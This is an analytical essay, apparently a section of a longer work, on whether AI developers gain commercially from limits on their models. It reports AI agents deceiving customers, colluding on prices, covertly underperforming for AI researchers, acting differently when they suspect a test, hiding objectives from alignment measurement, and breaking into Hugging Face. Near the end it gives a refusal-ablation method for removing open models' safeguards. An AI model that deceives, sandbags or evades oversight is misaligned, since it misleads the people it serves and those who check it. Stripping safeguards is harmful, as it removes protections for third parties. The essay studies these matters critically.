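For the sales task, a model received the description of a real electronic product on Amazon and wrote two pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personal histories, commented on each pitch and chose one. In the first training method, called rejection fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model to produce more text like the winning pitch and discarded the loser. In the second, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments, which can teach it which parts of a pitch worked. The other two tasks used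 political candidates' biographies with an audience of simulated voters, and news articles with an audience of simulated social media users.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on new products, candidates and articles. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | How often the trained model beat the original | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
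|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, then 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, then 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, then 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, then 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, then 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, then 4.8% |

The study's headline figures sound more dramatic because they give increases in misconduct relative to low starting rates. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, for example, was from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's pitches.

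The first two pairs also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised its deception by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deception comes from text feedback, which raised sales slightly less. In the election pair, the vote gain comes from Llama and the disinformation figure from Qwen, whose vote gain in that run was only 2.4%. The social media figures all come from the same run.

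El and Zou show that training for popularity can make models less truthful, even when their instructions tell them to stick to the facts. Misconduct rose in nine of ten combinations of model and type of misconduct. The study is much weaker evidence that the lies won customers. Llama's training added about three deceptive pitches per 1,000. Even if each of those had turned a certain loss into a win, together they would account for only 0.3 percentage points of the 5.9-point gain in its win rate. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggerations too mild for the checker to flag.

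Across models, larger gains did not consistently come with more deception. Qwen's rate of deceptive pitches rose by 40%, but it gained almost no sales. On social media, Llama won more of the audience while spreading less disinformation. Qwen's social media posts are the one clear case in the table where a large gain came with a large increase in false claims. A developer could probably keep most of the gains in sales by removing false pitches from the winning ones before training on them, though someone would have to test that to be sure.

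Simulated customers may also differ from real ones. GPT-4o mini played all twenty personas, so a trained model might just learn what GPT-4o mini likes. El and Zou checked this by showing people pairs of Llama's pitches. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This is very close to the simulated result of 55.9%, which is good evidence that the simulated customers can predict a first impression. But the participants only said which pitch made them more likely to buy. They never paid for the product, found out that it lacked a promised feature, returned it or wrote a bad review. The study therefore measures a seller's gains from a misleading pitch but omits nearly all the possible losses.

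### What the simulations leave out

Vending-Bench has a similar gap. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price as factors that affect sales, but doesn't mention how the business has treated its customers. A real customer who loses money to a vending machine may avoid it afterwards, tell colleagues, or ask the card company to reverse the charge. If simulated sales don't respond to refused refunds, refusing them costs the business almost nothing.

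The one-year limit would favor misconduct even if customers did remember. Suppose a customer who gets a $5 refund keeps buying drinks that earn the machine 5 cents a day in profit, while one who doesn't get it never returns. The refund pays for itself only if the machine runs for at least another 100 days. To maximize its final balance in a simulation that ends on day 365, a model should therefore stop paying refunds around day 265, whereas a real business with no planned closing date would still have reason to pay them.

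The simulations also leave out courts. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and executives can go to prison for it. Agents in the simulated Arena can report unfair behavior, but a cartel that nobody reports can raise prices by a third with no risk of investigation. The simulations therefore mostly measure the profit from going ahead, G in the refusal rule, and include little of what G is weighed against. They are likely to overstate how profitable misconduct is in a business that customers can leave and regulators can fine.

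How much that matters for conduct depends on why a model behaves well. Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse unethical actions for fear of the consequences, whereas older Claude models had often given ethical reasons. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when its testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend more on how easy the misconduct is to detect than on how harmful it is. Such an agent might behave quite well at a lender that regulators watch closely, but badly at a factory that nobody inspects.

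Models also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of a simulation. This could make agents look less ethical than they would be with real people. It can also make them look less competent. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the solo lead with $16,484, while Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th with $9,628. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, Fable 5.2 remembered the paper behind the benchmark and treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as traps. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Its timidity explains only part of the poor result, but it is another influence on the balance unrelated to whether honesty pays.

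Tests with real businesses avoid some of these problems. Futurism reports that an AI agent running a kiosk in a newspaper's offices started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit with real money. In early results from December 2026, all 15 businesses had lost money, including one that sells funeral programs and one that offers next-day translations. Together they had made 12 sales and lost about $2,700.

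MMM-Bench has real customers who can complain, demand their money back or sue, so over time it could show whether an agent that misleads them loses business. So far it can't show much about ethics, because ten of the businesses have no customers to mislead. Even the ranking by profit is hard to interpret, because the business with the smallest loss, $18, had sold nothing, while one that had made four sales had lost $177. If some of the businesses become profitable, the comparison will again mix the effects of honesty with those of competence and of luck in picking a good idea. Comparing the same business with and without a particular deception would solve that problem, but it would require deceiving real people.

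## How AI companies that set limits have fared commercially

The last premise of the argument is that developers win customers by building advisers that refuse some requests. Simulated businesses can't test this, because researchers choose the models that run them. A few real AI companies have limited what their products will do, and their commercial results offer some evidence. The best-known case involved an unusual client, the Pentagon, which Anthropic turned down in February 2026.

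### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By early 2026 the American military was using Claude to analyze intelligence and plan operations, including on classified networks. Anthropic's contracts ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused on February 26.

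Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but that current models aren't reliable enough to run them. The limit on surveillance protects people who have no part in the contract, so it is a clear case of social alignment. The limit on autonomous weapons is partly a supplier's warning that the product can't do the job, and it protects the client's soldiers as well as civilians.

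The government penalized Anthropic as well as replacing it. A senior official had already told Axios that the company would "pay a price", according to Scientific American. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to take its place, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). In early March the Pentagon formally named Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts and so didn't affect most customers.

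The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of the company as a supply chain risk. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the contract dispute, could make it unreliable for military operations. The dissenting judge answered that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk. Outside the military too, a client that expects an adviser to carry out every lawful instruction will regard a possible refusal as a defect.

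### Sign-ups, lost contracts and revenue

Consumers rewarded Anthropic at once. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after the government cut the company off (Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026)), and more than a million people signed up each day the following week. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*. The number of free Claude users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year (Fortune, 2026), but some of that growth came before the dispute.

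Businesses reacted differently. When Anthropic sued in March, its executives told the court what the company had lost or expected to lose. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports the main figures.

| Business at risk | Amount |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | over $150 million a year |
| All public-sector sales expected in 2026 | over $500 million a year |
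| Talks with financial institutions | about $180 million |
| A partner's switch to a rival model for a drug-agency project | over $100 million |
| Contract with a financial technology firm | cut from $10 million to $5 million |
| Whole company's 2026 revenue | down by "multiple billions" |

Anthropic was asking a judge to intervene, so it had reason to stress the damage. But the cuts by private customers are informative, because those firms feared being associated with a company the government was punishing and did not object to the two limits.

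Could the new users have made up for this? Suppose 5% of them went on to pay $20 a month. A day with a million sign-ups would then be worth

1,000,000 × 0.05 × $240 = $12 million a year.

At that rate, replacing the Pentagon contracts would take about two weeks, but replacing $3 billion would take more than eight months. Enthusiasm after a news story rarely lasts that long. Free users also cost money to serve.

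Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 (Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. These figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled in the first full quarter after the blacklisting. At the third quarter's pace, losing all its public-sector business would cost Anthropic less than 1% of its revenue.

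This growth doesn't show whether the refusal helped or hurt revenue, which might have grown even faster without it. Mowshowitz blames the slower growth in the third quarter mainly on model quality, saying that users disliked several Claude models but were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, customers cared more about how well the models worked than about which company had stood up to the Pentagon.

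An event study might have separated these effects, but Anthropic had no public share price in February. It listed on November 19, raising a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026) and were down to $81.91 by November 24 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). Investors will evidently put large sums into a company that openly restricts its clients, but they were buying revenue that had grown fourteenfold in a year, and the restrictions didn't change in the week the price fell.

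### Is the ethical image just marketing?

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, expects shareholders' demands to take priority over safety, and quotes the law professor Ann Lipton's view that the real constraint on the company's social impulses is that "Anthropic needs money". In July, nearly every major AI company signed a letter supporting open-weight models, but Anthropic declined, citing the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Bokhari (2026), in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, suspects that it mostly wants to hold back cheaper competitors. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that proprietary models would gain market share if every model had to refuse the same requests. This gives Bokhari's suspicion some support, though a rule that increases a company's profits may still be a good one.

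People worried about AI risk have criticized Anthropic from the other direction. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of Anthropic's stock listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems building more powerful AI by themselves. Anthropic responds that it wants a "race to the top", in which it pushes rivals to compete on safety by proving that a careful company can succeed.

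If the ethical image is marketing, that supports the fifth premise, because it means a profit-seeking company believes that limits sell. But marketing requires only limits that customers can see and approve of. Bokhari mentions a case that failed this test, in which Anthropic had its Fable 5 model covertly give AI researchers less help with their work, then reversed the change after they found out. Refusing to help with mass surveillance made Anthropic popular with people who feared being watched, but few people will download an app because it rejected a lender's misleading fee.

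Marketing doesn't explain every limit Anthropic has set. Amodei writes that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is a lot for a company that made $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025. But the decision may also have served Anthropic's interests by keeping Claude away from potential rivals.

Whether the limits will last depends partly on who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct" (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). This is close to a legal version of social alignment. An independent trust elects three of the seven directors (Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). The trust also nominates a fourth,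 who must be approved by a committee that the founders are likely to control. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the other three.

Outside shareholders therefore can't vote the limits away, but the founders could drop them. The founders may feel more pressure from bills than from shareholders. Franzen reports that a single equipment lease commits Anthropic to about $125 billion in rent over five years, while 80% of its revenue depends on how much customers choose to use each month. A company in that position can't risk annoying many large customers at once. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that Anthropic won't slow its research unless the whole industry does.

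### OpenAI, Moonshot and xAI

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) mentions more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Such delays hurt a company commercially, but the harm was probably modest in this case, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Clients would also have hated the shelved model's faults. OpenAI held back a product that would have served its users badly, much as it had withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o update soon after releasing it. A market for user alignment should encourage both decisions.

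In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, arguing that the company should have foreseen the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). No court has ruled on the claim. If the state wins, the law, rather than a loss of customers, will have made a developer pay for harming a third party.

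The Chinese developer Moonshot tried another kind of limit by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking, and Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. By December Kimi K3.1 Pro led an independent ranking of open-weight models (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026), so a small limit on one skill evidently didn't stop it from being competitive.

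Elon Musk's company xAI, by contrast, introduced its chatbot Grok in 2023 as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that xAI had taken in about $107 million and lost about $1.46 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That month, people were using Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. An EU ban on "nudification" apps took effect in December.

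Yet xAI raised $20 billion in the middle of the scandal. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it the next month and raised $75 billion when it went public in June. That listing is a poor measure of what investors thought of Grok, because they were also investing in SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. Still, xAI's reputation for few restrictions didn't stop it from raising money, though it didn't bring in revenue close to Anthropic's.

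### What four companies can show

Comparing Anthropic with xAI is weak evidence that limits pay, because xAI is younger, had fewer business customers and might have sold just as little with stricter rules. The comparison has the same weaknesses as the early studies of ethical firms, and a sample of only two. Revenue from good products may also let a company set limits, which is the slack resources explanation again. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer because programmers and large companies were buying so much from it, while a struggling developer might have signed.

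The Pentagon case is also a poor guide to ordinary refusals because both the cost and the benefit of refusing were unusual. The cost was unusually high because this client could order other agencies to stop buying and frighten private firms, whereas most clients who are refused can only go elsewhere. The benefit was unusual because the refusal made headlines around the world. An adviser that declines to draft a lender's fee faces no blacklist and gains no surge of new users.

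A company's public stand is also different from its model's behavior. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to drop two clauses from a contract. In the same year, several Claude models lied to suppliers in simulated businesses. A customer who chose Claude because of the dispute might have got an adviser that readily helps with small deceptions.

Developers could produce much better evidence. A developer could offer business customers the same model, randomly assign them a stricter or looser policy on, for example, misleading sales material, and compare how much each group spent over the next year. Because both groups would use the same model, differences in model quality would not affect the comparison. The test would need safeguards for people whom the looser policy might hurt, and a developer that found that refusals reduced its revenue might prefer not to publish the result.

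### Does competition push developers toward alignment?

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that markets have already selected for aligned AI. Companies rushing to release new models need to find faults quickly, so they have built automated auditors. One of these, Petri, puts a model through long, realistic scenarios that tempt it to deceive, flatter or sabotage, and a second model scores what it does. Developers can then train their models to score better. During 2025 the scores improved substantially at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even as their models became more capable.

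Competition might improve user alignment because a model that deceives its client or sabotages the work is a bad product, and developers can easily test for these faults and then fix them. But Rinehart calls xAI, which faced the same competition, "a different story altogether", so competition alone can't be the cause. The developers' own values, or the kind of customers they wanted, must also have mattered.

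The scores may also be getting less reliable. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as a result (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue. Even then, developers will compete on the score, because it is what they and their customers can see.

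### Models whose refusals anyone can remove

The political scientist Sarah Kreps asks, in Ortutay's article, whether American developers will loosen their guardrails as open Chinese models take their customers. Removing an open-weight model's refusals is fairly easy. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, described a method that needs no retraining. A language model represents each request internally as a long list of numbers, or vector. They averaged the vectors for harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction r that the model relies on when it refuses. They then removed that direction from every table of weights, W, that adds to the model's internal vectors:

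W′ = W − r rᵀ W.

The altered model rarely refuses, and its other abilities hardly change.

Moonshot's approach is harder to undo, because this method can't restore knowledge that a model never learned. Someone would have to train the model on hacking material. But no developer could protect borrowers or the river by withholding knowledge, because designing an honest fee takes the same knowledge as designing a misleading one, and a model that can plan lawful waste disposal can also plan dumping.

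In the earlier example, dumping leaves the factory $8.5 million better off on average. If an altered open model costs a few thousand dollars to set up, a refusal by the factory's usual adviser adds only that much to its costs and doesn't protect the water. Open models are some months behind the best ones, but they are good enough to plan the dumping.

Refusals could be easier for developers to afford if clients can send refused requests to open models. A client that moves only those requests takes away a few dollars of business but remains a customer. Clients have reason to stay only while the developer's model is better, however. If open models catch up, clients tired of refusals can move all their work, and the limits will start to cost the developer significant revenue.

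### Making developers liable

Proposed American laws would push the other way. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Liability could change a developer's behavior much more easily than a client's, because the developer gains so little from any one harm. It should refuse when

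q × L > m,

where q is the chance that helping leads to a successful claim, L is what the developer would have to pay, and m is its profit from helping. Suppose a dumping plan brings the developer $5 in usage fees and could cost it $5 million in damages. Refusing pays if the chance of a claim is above one in a million. The same $5 million wouldn't deter the factory, which has $10 million to gain.

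Large clients have more leverage. If a client that brings in $1 million a year in profit threatens to leave over the refusal, refusing makes financial sense only if the chance of a claim exceeds 20%. More than 1,900 customers each spent at least $1 million with Anthropic in the year to September, so such threats could matter.

The word "unintended" may also exclude the most important cases. It plausibly covers agents that break into another company's computers, or an adviser that hires an illegal dumper when the factory asked for lawful disposal. But it may not cover an adviser that drafts a misleading fee on request, because the client intended that result. Depending on how Congress worded the law and how courts read it, it might reward developers for keeping their models obedient and contained without giving them any reason to make the models refuse such requests.

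Liability is also limited in the worst cases, because a company can't pay more than it has. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If someone strips the refusals from a downloaded Chinese model, an American court may be able to hold only the client responsible. Strict liability for American developers alone could therefore send some harmful requests to the models least likely to refuse them.
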